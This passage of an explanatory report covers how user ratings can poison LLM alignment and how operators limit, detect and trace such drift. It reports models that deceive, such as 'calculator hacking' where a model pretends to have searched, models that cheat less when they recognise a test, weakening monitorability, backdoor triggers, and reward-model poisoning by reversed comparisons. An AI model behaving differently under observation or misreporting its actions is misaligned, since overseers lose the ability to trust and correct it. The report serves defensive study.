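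*Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) defines a local version of differential privacy, which covers everything a user has ranked and adds randomness before the data reach the operator. This protects privacy, but a dishonest user could skip the random step and send anything, so it would not restrain an attacker in the same way.

Useful models need a much larger ε than 0.1. In *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using 50 comparisons from each of 1,800 users. With an ε of 3, every private method they tried produced a model that won fewer than half of its comparisons with the starting model. Raising ε to 8 increased their own method's win rate on one model from 39% to 63%. But e^8 is about 3,000, so even one user could in theory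 make an unlikely outcome about 3,000 times as likely. The guarantee therefore offers almost no defence against poisoning, although limiting each user's effect and adding noise may still help in practice.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler method, randomly flipping people's choices, which shows why this kind of protection makes training less accurate. To protect a user's 50 choices together with an ε of 8, the operator can keep each true choice only about 54% of the time, barely better than a coin toss.

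### Judging the content instead of the user

Operators can also filter training examples by their content instead of limiting each person's influence. This removes harmful examples whether they came from an attacker or a sincere user. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) built such a filter for preference data by examining a reward model's internal activity. They found 32 patterns related to safety, such as one that responds to text promoting harm, and used them to score how much safer the preferred answer in each comparison looked than the rejected one. New reward models trained without a small number of the lowest-scoring comparisons were better at recognising safe answers.

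The scores were just as useful for an attack. When the researchers reversed a small number of the comparisons that taught safety most strongly, the reward models became much worse at judging safety, while their performance on ordinary chat hardly changed. As with the selective attack on DPO, an ordinary user could not do this. The method is also partly circular, because the reward model that defines "safe" itself learned from preference data. An operator would need to train that model on comparisons outsiders could not influence.

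Filters also let through borderline examples, which were enough to make Williams and colleagues' therapy assistant harmful. A false headline about the stock market, like those in *LLM Hypnosis*, contains nothing a safety filter is likely to recognise.

A separate safety reward, like the one Meta used alongside hearts, keeps the users' data but outweighs it. If the operator also limits the range of the score learned from users, the safety reward can give a guarantee that holds for any number of attackers. None of the limits on users offers comparable protection against a large group. Suppose the user score ranges from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.1, and the safety score has a weight of 0.9. However many people upvote a harmful answer, their votes can add at most 0.1 to its total, so the safe answer wins whenever its safety score is more than about 0.11 higher.

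The weak point is the safety score, which must recognise the harm and apply to the request in question. Meta's safety score did not apply to ordinary prompts. Giving users' ratings a low weight also means that the operator learns little from them, even about things users judge best, such as tone and length.

### Keeping lessons in a user's own memory

An operator can keep an assistant's shared weights fixed and store what it learns from each user as notes, which the assistant retrieves only when that user returns. If someone insists that bleach and vinegar are safe to mix, the worst result is that the assistant later gives that person bad advice. Adversarial users can't change the assistant's behaviour for anyone else this way, however many of them there are.

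Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, show that models can learn a lot from notes of this kind. They tested Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 on 97 simulated customer service tasks at a bank. The models attempted every task four times and could write down a rule after each attempt. When told only whether it had succeeded, Mistral Large solved 1.6 times as many tasks as a version without memory, which could also search the bank's policy documents. With corrections after failures, it solved 2.6 times as many. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 25% to 40% with corrections.

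However, all users share this system's memory, so a note from one conversation becomes available in everyone else's. Each model even improved by reading the other's notes. This gives one user a new way to affect all the others without any change to the weights. The system filters out malicious notes and ranks notes partly by whether they have proved useful, but the feedback in the experiment was always correct, so the results don't show how well these protections work against users who give false feedback. Shared notes do have an advantage over shared weights, because an operator can read a bad note and delete it.

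Separate memories would probably have lost much of the improvement, because the lessons concerned the bank's rules, which are the same for every customer, and each new customer's memory would have started empty. Personal memory suits preferences about length, layout or tone much better than facts. It also doesn't protect gameable users. A chatbot therapist that remembers how much a patient likes encouragement to drink can do that patient more harm, even if its other patients are safe.

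### The cost to honest minorities

The main objection to these defences is that they also exclude honest people whose ratings look unusual. Suppose most users like a cheerful answer that recommends mixing bleach and vinegar, and a few chemists give it a thumbs-down. A screening method that compares each user with a model trained on everyone's ratings will flag the chemists as suspicious. If the operator drops their data, it loses the only ratings that could have corrected the mistake.

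Several of the methods carry this risk. Cai and Li assume in their analysis that all users prefer the stronger model equally often, so someone with different needs can look inattentive, although they suggest grouping similar users when the assumption fails. The private training method of Zhang and colleagues compares the users in each training step. It always drops a user whose data are similar in direction to those of fewer than half of the other users, and always keeps one whose data are similar to those of at least two thirds. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives more weight to annotators who seem reliable, assuming that every comparison has a hidden true preference. The paper says this isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but the calculation still treats consistent disagreement as error or bias.

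A median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose 90 people slightly prefer answers laid out as tables, by 0.1 points, and ten people who use screen readers prefer lists by 5 points. The average favours lists by 0.41 points, while the median favours tables by 0.1. Most people would probably consider the average the better result here. But ten liars who claimed to feel that strongly would move the average just as far, and Kleine Buening and colleagues exploit this weakness in their example. A method that uses only the ratings can't respond to the screen-reader users while resisting liars who submit the same ratings.

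One argument for limits is that without them, honest minorities also lose influence, because the busiest accounts submit far more ratings. On the service with a million users, a minority of 20,000 people who rate as rarely as everyone else would leave about 200 ratings a week. That is 1% of the total when 1,000 adversarial users rate everything, and a cap of one rating per account raises it to 1.8%. The cap applies regardless of people's opinions, so a minority that rarely rates loses almost nothing. Differential privacy also applies the same limit to everyone, but very small groups lose more influence under it. A guarantee that ten attackers can barely affect the outcome also applies to the ten speakers of a rare dialect.

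The objection therefore applies strongly to removing people because they disagree, but only weakly to caps and random requests for ratings. An operator can still use disagreement as a reason to look more closely. Checking the facts would show that the chemists are right and expose the attackers, even though both groups look equally unusual in the ratings. With personal memory, the assistant could give lists to people who use screen readers without changing anyone else's answers. Neither remedy helps the professional cleaner who sincerely thinks the assistant gives too many warnings, because no fact settles how cautious it should be with everyone. The operator has to decide that, and if it uses a statistical filter that drops the cleaner's ratings, it makes the decision without anyone noticing.

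Average results can hide such losses. If a filter made answers worse for 2% of users and their satisfaction fell from 80% to 40%, overall satisfaction would fall by only 0.8 percentage points. Most of the improvements Cai and Li report for their filter are several times larger, so an operator who looked only at the average could count a filter that did this harm as a success.

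## Detecting a shift after release

Any of the defences above can fail unnoticed, so an operator also needs to measure how the released assistant behaves. The simplest method is to grade a sample of conversations from each period and compare the shares that contain a harmful answer. Most conversations are harmless, so the samples have to be very large.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

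If the harmful share is p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second, the number of conversations the operator needs from each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so when there is no change, the test reports one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real change of this size, at 80%. For a rise from 1 to 2 harmful conversations in 100,000, n is 7.84 × 0.00003 / 0.00001², or about 2.4 million in each period. The two samples would then contain about 24 and 47 harmful conversations. Detecting a larger rise, from 1 to 10 in 100,000, takes only about 106,000 conversations per period.

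Rates this low occur in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic. Most occurred at rates between 3 and 350 per 100,000 replies. Unsafe answers about self-harm fell from 5.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 3.7 with GPT-5.4. By the formula, confirming a fall of that size would take about 4 million replies from each model, but the study had about 1.3 million conversations from four models.

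The formula also assumes that the two periods differ only because of chance and the change itself. In ChatGPT's traffic, the typical variation between weeks under one model was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. Some of the weekly variation may reflect updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions. An operator that compares one week with the next could therefore get a statistically significant result that training did not cause.

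Nobody can read millions of conversations, so operators use a classifier, usually another language model, to find the harmful ones. Its mistakes matter more when harm is rare:

flagged share = (share of harm it catches) × p + (false-alarm rate) × (1 − p)

Suppose the classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If the true rate of harmful conversations doubles from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the flagged share rises only from 100.9 to 101.8 in 100,000. Detecting that rise takes nearly 200 million conversations per period. More data wouldn't help if the false-alarm rate changed. A rise from 0.100% to 0.101%, perhaps because a new version of the assistant writes in a different style, would look like a doubling of harm.

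If people read everything the classifier flags and judge it correctly, the requirement falls back to about 2.6 million conversations, of which they would read about 2,600 per period. They still wouldn't see the harm that the classifier missed. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its monitor for cheating on cases that staff had found by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed, and it treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

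### Steady averages and changing cohorts

A cohort is a subset of users or requests for which the operator measures the assistant's answers separately. In a hypothetical example, a service handles a million conversations a day before and after an update.

| Requests | Conversations per day | Harmful before | Harmful after | Rate per 100,000 before | Rate per 100,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
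| Household chemicals | 10,000 | 1 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Everything else | 990,000 | 99 | 80 | 10 | 8.1 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The update made the assistant slightly safer on most subjects and 20 times as dangerous on household chemicals, and the overall rate didn't change. Measuring conversations about household chemicals separately would reveal the problem within a day. But a single subject has less data, so smaller changes take longer to detect. If the rate for household chemicals had only doubled, from 10 to 20 per 100,000, the operator would need about 235,000 conversations on the subject from each period, which is 24 days of traffic.

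Dividing the traffic into many cohorts also produces false alarms. An operator that tests 200 cohorts at the 5% level should expect about ten alarms even when nothing has changed. The standard correction is to divide the 5% among the tests, which leaves 0.025% for each. The 1.96 in the formula then becomes 3.66, and every cohort needs about 2.6 times as much data. Another approach, which needs less data, is to treat each alarm as provisional and check it on fresh conversations. Neither approach helps with a backdoor that has a secret trigger, since the operator doesn't know which requests to put in the cohort.

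Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three product changes that made its coding assistant worse in March and April 2026. Each change affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first Anthropic could not tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its tests did not reproduce the problems.

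### Fixed prompts and replayed conversations

An operator can give the old and new versions the same prompts so that week-to-week changes in users' requests don't affect the comparison. A fixed test set is cheap to run and can concentrate on dangerous subjects, but it may not represent what users ask. OpenAI keeps sets of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Its test for extremist content found no unsafe answers from GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, while the rate of such answers in real traffic rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000.

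Replaying real conversations gives a more representative test than fixed test sets do. OpenAI takes a conversation from recent traffic, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write one and grades it. It developed the method to forecast behaviour before release, and it runs the same graders on real traffic afterwards. In 13 cases, the real rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction in 12 of them, and the fixed sets did so in 7. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, though, the forecasts were no better than assuming no change from the previous model.

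The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2. To find the reason, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. The large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the replay system and the live one, not from changes in what users asked. After release, the same check can show whether harm has risen because users are asking for different things or because the model answers the same requests differently.

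The replay sample left out users who had not allowed their data to be used for improving models, business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments. Replay also tests only one reply at a time, so it may miss harm that builds up over a long exchange.

### Watching for drift continuously

An operator that runs a new 5% test every day has about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm in two weeks. Sequential tests solve this by keeping a running score that the operator can check at any time. Suppose the normal rate of harm is known to be 1 in 100,000, and the operator wants to notice a doubling. After n conversations, k of them harmful, the score is approximately

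score = 2^k × e^(−n/100,000)

Each harmful conversation doubles the score, and each harmless one lowers it very slightly. If the rate of harmful conversations hasn't changed, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the operator checks. After a million conversations, the expected ten harmful ones give a score of about 0.05, while 20 give about 48, which triggers an alarm. After a long quiet period the score is close to zero and slow to rise, so the operator has to restart it occasionally, and each restart brings another risk of up to 5% of a false alarm.

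*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a test of this type on answers to a fixed set of ordinary prompts. It converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its content, measures how much new answers differ from earlier ones, and adds up the evidence over time. The test doesn't use a definition of harm, so an alarm doesn't show whether the assistant has become worse.

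### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the operator first gives the new version to a small random group of users, often called a canary group, while everyone else keeps the old one. Both versions are then used by the same kinds of people during the same week's news, and fewer people are exposed if something goes wrong.

The small size of the canary group also limits what the operator can detect. On a service with a million conversations a day, a 1% canary group supplies 10,000 of them. Even if the operator knew the old version's rate of harm almost exactly, it would need about ten days to detect a rise from 1 to 10 in 100,000 conversations, and more than five months to detect a rise from 1 to 2. An operator that releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor does at its fastest, can catch only large or common faults this way.

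Anthropic already used canary groups when three infrastructure bugs damaged Claude's answers in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains that the first bug sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers from 5 August. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September. Its tests had missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Some of the damage was obvious, such as Thai characters in the middle of English answers, but a fluent, wrong answer about bleach would probably have been harder to spot. After the 2026 faults, Anthropic promised that any change that might make the model less capable would get broader tests, a gradual rollout and a "soak period", in which it runs for a while before wider release.

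An operator can roll a model back to an earlier version before understanding the fault. Anthropic reversed one of its 2025 changes for the model Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had been unable to reproduce the bug there. A shift learned from users is harder to undo. If the drift was slow, there may be no obvious last good version, and going far back also discards useful things the model has learned. Restoring old weights also leaves the bad ratings in the training data, so the next version can learn the same behaviour again.

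### Tracing a behaviour to its data

An operator that keeps old versions of its assistant can test them to find the first one with the new behaviour, then search what it added to training for that version. OpenAI did a similar search when it looked for mentions of goblins in its fine-tuning data.

The strongest evidence comes from retraining without the suspect data and checking whether the behaviour disappears. If one batch out of 1,000 is responsible, the operator can find it in about ten training runs by repeatedly removing half of the remaining suspect batches. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it removed lines from its coding assistant's instructions to see what each one did. It found that a limit on answer length had lowered one test score by 3%. Unlike tests of training data, these tests did not require training a new model each time.

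The search can also fail because several batches may each be enough to cause the behaviour, so removing any one of them changes nothing. A text search wouldn't have found the cause in Clarke and colleagues' experiment, where a model learned to answer in German from lists of numbers. Tracing a bad batch to the people who supplied it requires records that link ratings to accounts, which operators often remove to protect privacy. Anthropic says the 2025 bugs were harder to find because its privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

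### Faults that nobody is looking for

Most of these tools measure faults that the operator has already named. OpenAI also uses language models to search its traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, it sampled about 700,000 conversations and assumed the search would detect any new kind that appeared in at least ten of them. On that assumption, the search would almost certainly have found any new kind more common than about 2.9 in 100,000, and it found none. The assumption has had little testing, because the only new fault OpenAI knows of from the period, calculator hacking, was fairly common. The search would have caught it.

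*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes another approach, in which language models look for conversations where the user's mood gets worse and then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for it in conversations where the user's mood got worse as in others. In one, it gave a user step-by-step advice on making a girl cry. In another, it helped write increasingly intense pleas for money that may have been part of a scam.

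This search depends on users being unhappy. Sheahan calls the possible scam a fortunate catch, because the judge had classified the pleas the user was drafting as the user's own distress. The search would have missed a calm user who received the same help. If 5% of conversations showed a decline in mood, and those were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, about 90% of violations would be in the other 95%.

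User approval is an even worse measure after a shift caused by ratings. An assistant that has learned to please people who want harmful answers will get good ratings from them, so the harm may look like an improvement in a staged release judged by user satisfaction. OpenAI missed the GPT-4o problem in roughly this way. It is safer to use judges whose standards don't come from users' ratings, such as a chemist for the bleach question.

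### Models that recognise tests

Current models can usually distinguish tests from real conversations. When Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, seemed to make the tests recognisable.

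Models that recognise a test don't always behave differently, and when they do, their behaviour can improve or worsen. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured substantially improved its results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

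A newer model did behave differently when told about the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7% in Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% in its predecessor, Fable 5.1. These results are tentative and come from one task, but they show why drift is hard to detect when a model can recognise tests. Cheating fell by 23 percentage points between the two versions without the line and by 46 with it, so part of the apparent improvement in an obvious test may come from the newer model being better at recognising that it is being tested.

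Reading a model's written reasoning can help, but OpenAI found that reasoning about oversight sometimes became so elaborate that researchers couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from tests of models before release, that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. They are mainly concerned with agents that work alone on long tasks while a monitor reads their actions and reasoning. Operators that use language models to grade chats for deception also depend on readable reasoning.

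A test can miss a habit learned from users, even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested, because the prompt may lack the cue that triggers the habit. This happened with the therapy chatbot that targeted gullible users. Replayed conversations are more likely to contain the cue.

### What outsiders can establish

People outside the company can send an assistant the same prompts repeatedly and compare the answers. The most sensitive methods look at single tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a project that requested one token every hour from each of 189 model services, run by 10 providers, and recorded the probabilities the models gave. Over more than four months, it found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services.

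Many services don't reveal probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gets round this with prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. The chance of getting the first of the two is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where d is the gap between the model's internal scores for the tokens and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its top choice. At an exact tie, each token appears half the time. If an update moves the gap to 0.05, the first token's chance rises to only 51% at a temperature of 1, but to over 99% at 0.01. A few cheap requests can therefore reveal a tiny change. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that sees only the model's output.

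These methods detect any kind of change, and most changes are harmless. To find out whether a particular answer has become more common, an outsider has to ask about it directly. Showing that the bad tip about bleach has gone from 1% to 5% of replies takes about 280 requests before the change and 280 after, so someone must have thought to test for it before the change happened. For a broader picture, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed 100,000 public WildChat conversations. In about 64% of comparisons, this correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing. Its estimates of how often a model would misbehave were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's private data.

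Finding the cause of a shift is much harder than detecting it. New weights, different instructions, a routing error or a fault in the hardware's software can all change the answers, and Anthropic's two accounts include examples of each except new weights. An outsider may also be testing the wrong product. The 2026 faults affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, which developers use to send requests directly to the model, so a test through the API would have missed them. Even if new weights were clearly responsible, an outsider couldn't tell from the answers whether users' ratings, paid annotators or the operator's own reward had shaped them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that when some of the providers were asked about suspected changes, two of them, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details.

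## What an operator can promise

Outsiders can rarely trace a change in an assistant to its users, so they depend partly on what the operator promises. The promises could cover the data the operator uses, the procedures it follows, how often the assistant gives harmful answers, or whether a group of users can shift the model.

| Promise | What would make it true | Who could check it | How an operator could keep it in letter only |
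|---|---|---|---|
| "We don't train on your conversations" | Every training run leaves them out | An auditor with access to the training data | Train a reward model on the conversations, then train the assistant on its scores |
| "We test every version for harmful advice before release" | The test takes place and can stop a release | An auditor who sees the results and the release decisions | Use prompts that lack the cue for the bad behaviour |
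| "Fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations contain a harmful answer" | The rate is that low under a published definition of harm | Anyone with the definition and a random sample of conversations | Define harm narrowly, or let one subject get worse while the average holds |
| "No group of users can change the answers other people get" | The weights don't depend on users, or the training method limits their influence | An expert who can inspect the training code | Limit each account and let one person open thousands |

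An operator can keep a promise about data or procedures by controlling its own conduct. For example, after OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, it promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch. But the rate of harm also depends on users. If more people ask about dangerous subjects next month, the rate can rise even if the model hasn't changed, so an operator is safer reporting last month's rate than guaranteeing next month's.

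Even a claim about past behaviour needs a lot of evidence. If a random sample of n conversations contains no harmful answers, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of "fewer than 1 in 100,000", the operator therefore needs a sample of about 300,000 conversations with no harmful answers. If the true rate were half that limit, a sample of this size would contain 1.5 harmful answers on average, and would contain none only 22% of the time.

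The promise that no group can change the answers, taken literally, rules out learning from users at all. If a group of a million honest users corrects the same mistake and the operator trains on their corrections, the model ought to change. A promise that an operator could keep would have to limit how much a group of a given size can change the answers. Differential privacy provides limits of this form, but they are too loose to guarantee much at the settings needed for a useful model.

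### What the operators' terms cover

In their terms for users, the large operators mainly make promises about data. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and an opt-out covers only new conversations. If someone who has opted out gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

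Anthropic has a similar exception. Under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the company will train on a conversation that the user has rated, or that its systems have flagged for safety review, even if the user has opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states only that the company "may" train on feedback. The company stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it.

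Google's exception is the broadest. Users of its assistant Gemini can stop Google from training on their future chats by turning off a setting called Keep activity. But if they then send feedback, the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows Google to use that feedback along with the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years. The setting also doesn't control whether Google turns chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

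Meta is less explicit about ratings. It trains on people's interactions with its AI and says that labels on its training data may include human ratings. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced a form that people in the EU could use to object, covering both their public posts and their interactions with Meta's AI. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only people in Brazil and Europe could opt out, although anyone could keep a chat out of future training by deleting it. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that users of Muse, Meta's newer personal agent, can opt out of training.

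| Operator | When it may train on personal chats | Does opting out cover a rated conversation? | How long it keeps feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | No | Not stated |
| Anthropic | Unless the user turns training off | No | Up to 5 years |
| Google | While Keep activity is on | No, and feedback adds the last 24 hours of chats | Up to 3 years once reviewed |
| Meta | By default, with an objection form in the EU | Not stated | Not stated |

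OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default. But Anthropic tells its business customers that a chat can be used for training if a user rates it with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Opting out protects a user's privacy but doesn't keep attackers out, since people who want to influence training won't opt out. It can even increase their share of the data. Suppose 0.1% of users are adversarial and they write as many messages as everyone else. If 90% of ordinary users opt out and no adversarial users do, the adversarial share of the conversations available for training rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The exception for ratings has the opposite effect, because it keeps the ratings of honest users who have opted out.

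Privacy promises can also make an attack harder to undo. A dishonest rating given to Claude today could remain available for training until 2031. If Anthropic bans the account next year, it may be unable to find the account's old ratings because it has removed the link to the user. Google also disconnects reviewed feedback from accounts. An operator could replace each user's ID with a random code, which would let it cap or delete one account's ratings without revealing the user's identity to the people who train the model.

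Operators can change their terms, so a promise about data may last only until the next revision. In earlier terms, Anthropic promised not to train on users' non-public material, except for feedback and conversations flagged for review. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced training on ordinary chats, with a setting to refuse it. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change for the Open Terms Archive, which records how companies revise their terms. Outsiders can use such records to check the wording, but not what happens in a training run. Turning the setting off later doesn't undo past training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that the data stay in models already trained and in training runs already in progress.

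Meta has tried to make one promise about data hard to break. Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026) reported on a mode that, according to Meta, processes conversations where even the company can't see them. If the design works, Meta can't train on these chats even if it changes its mind. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) noted that questions remained about verifying the design. The privacy also makes safety harder to monitor. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* pointed out that it's unclear who can scrutinise an assistant when its operator can't see what people ask. Meta couldn't sample these chats to find out whether harmful answers had become more common.

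None of this guarantees that Claude's answers are correct. Anthropic provides Claude "as is", disclaims all warranties as far as the law allows, and tells users not to rely on an answer without checking it. Even if the operator keeps every promise about data, it has promised very little in the contract to someone who follows bad advice about bleach.

### European law and official guidance

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires some protection against these problems in high-risk AI systems. If such a system keeps learning after release, its provider must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, which the Act calls feedback loops. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

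OpenAI's goblins closely match a feedback loop, because the model's own outputs became training data. Dishonest ratings look more like data poisoning. However, Article 15 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, and a lawyer could argue that an account holder is authorised to press the thumbs-up button. Gameable users aren't attacking anything, so the rule on feedback loops is more likely to apply to their ratings.

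Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't cover most conversations with a general assistant. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for purposes listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or deciding who gets credit. A company that builds a chatbot into a hiring tool may have to comply, but wide use alone doesn't make a chatbot high-risk. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which require providers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the models' cybersecurity. Those rules are less specific about user feedback than Article 15.

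The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). An operator therefore can't yet claim that its compliance with Article 15 has been legally tested.

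In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends controlling access to training data, cleaning and validating the data, and recording where they came from. It considers poisoning aimed at particular inputs especially hard to defend against. When NIST released an earlier edition in 2024, it said that no foolproof defence existed and advised people to be wary of anyone who claimed otherwise. That advice applies to an operator who promises that no group can shift its model.

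In *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies from other countries tell developers to check and clean user feedback before adding it to a model, and to watch for both sudden and gradual changes in the model's behaviour. A later joint guide, *AI Data Security* (2025), recommends digital signatures, which reveal whether anyone has altered a piece of data. Signatures help against tampering with a stored dataset but not against dishonest ratings, because a valid signature shows only that a rating hasn't changed since the user gave it.

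### Never training on user data

An operator could avoid judging users' ratings by promising never to train on anything users supply. To keep this promise in full, it would have to exclude conversations, ratings and implicit signals from the assistant's training, the reward model and any filter that decides what the assistant learns. This would close all three routes into the weights, however many adversarial users there were, without the operator needing to identify them.

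An operator that promises not to train on user data loses information that only users have. A programmer knows whether a suggested fix worked, and someone who asked for a short answer knows whether the answer was short enough. Operators such as Cursor have reported modest gains from these signals, but the gains come from ordinary work that paid raters would find hard to imitate. Anthropic also argues that users' data help it detect scams and abuse and avoid flagging harmless conversations. Conversations flagged as attacks are user data too, so an operator that kept a strict promise couldn't use them to train its filters against later attacks.

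The operator could allow for this by promising only that it won't train the assistant itself on user data. It could then train separate safety filters on flagged conversations. Attackers could still try to affect the filters, for example by making innocent requests look dangerous so that the filters block them. The effect would be on refusals, though, and the operator could replace a bad filter without retraining the assistant.

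Even the strict promise leaves other data open to attack. Anthropic lists four kinds of training data: public web pages, third-party datasets, material from users, and data the company generates itself. An attacker who can't reach the model through user material can still plant text on the web, and the operator still has to worry about dishonest paid annotators.

Users' conversations can also reach the training data through the other sources. An operator that downloads public collections such as ShareChat and WildChat could say that it takes nothing from its users' accounts and still train on what users wrote. Data the operator generates with a model can also carry users' influence if that model was trained on ratings.

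A compromise is to let users influence which questions the operator works on, but not which answers it rewards. If many people complain about answers on household chemicals, the operator could ask chemists to write or grade new answers and train only on the chemists' work. Adversarial users could waste the chemists' time with false complaints, but they couldn't get the bad tip rewarded by voting for it. This preserves much of the value of users' complaints about facts. It is less suitable for tone and length, where users are the best judges, and paying the chemists is expensive.

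### Refusing whatever a few would misuse

Instead of making a promise about training, operators could also promise that the assistant will refuse to answer anything that even a few people would misuse. Taken literally, this would make the assistant almost useless, because some people could misuse advice on kitchen knives, medicine doses or train timetables.

Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, uses a different test. Claude usually can't verify who is asking, so Anthropic wants it to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Claude should decline some tasks even if only one person in a thousand, or one in a million, could use them to harm others. It can help with other tasks even if most people asking mean harm, because the possible damage is small or the benefit is large.

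In simple terms, refusing is better when

f × u × H > (1 − f) × B

Here f is the share of people who would misuse the answer, u is the chance that a refusal would stop one of them, H is the harm that person would do, and B is what an honest person loses by not getting help. The table uses invented numbers to compare two requests, each sent by a million people.

| | Is it safe to mix bleach and vinegar? | How can I make this virus spread more easily? |
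|---|---|---|
| People who would misuse the answer | 1,000 | 1 |
| Chance that a refusal stops each of them | 1% | 1% |
| Harm from each misuse | 1 injury | 1,000,000 deaths |
| Expected harm prevented by refusing | 10 injuries | 10,000 deaths |
| Help denied to honest people | A warning that would have saved 0.1% of them, or 999 people, from an injury | About an hour's extra work each |

Refusing the bleach question would prevent ten deliberate injuries and allow 999 accidental ones. A deliberate injury would have to count about 100 times as heavily as an accidental one for refusal to be the better policy. If the assistant refuses the virus question, honest people lose about a million hours in total, or 114 years, against an expected 10,000 deaths. The virus question is the one to refuse, even though a thousand times as many people ask the bleach question with bad intentions. The most important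 numbers, u and H, are also the hardest to estimate, so people can apply the same test and disagree.

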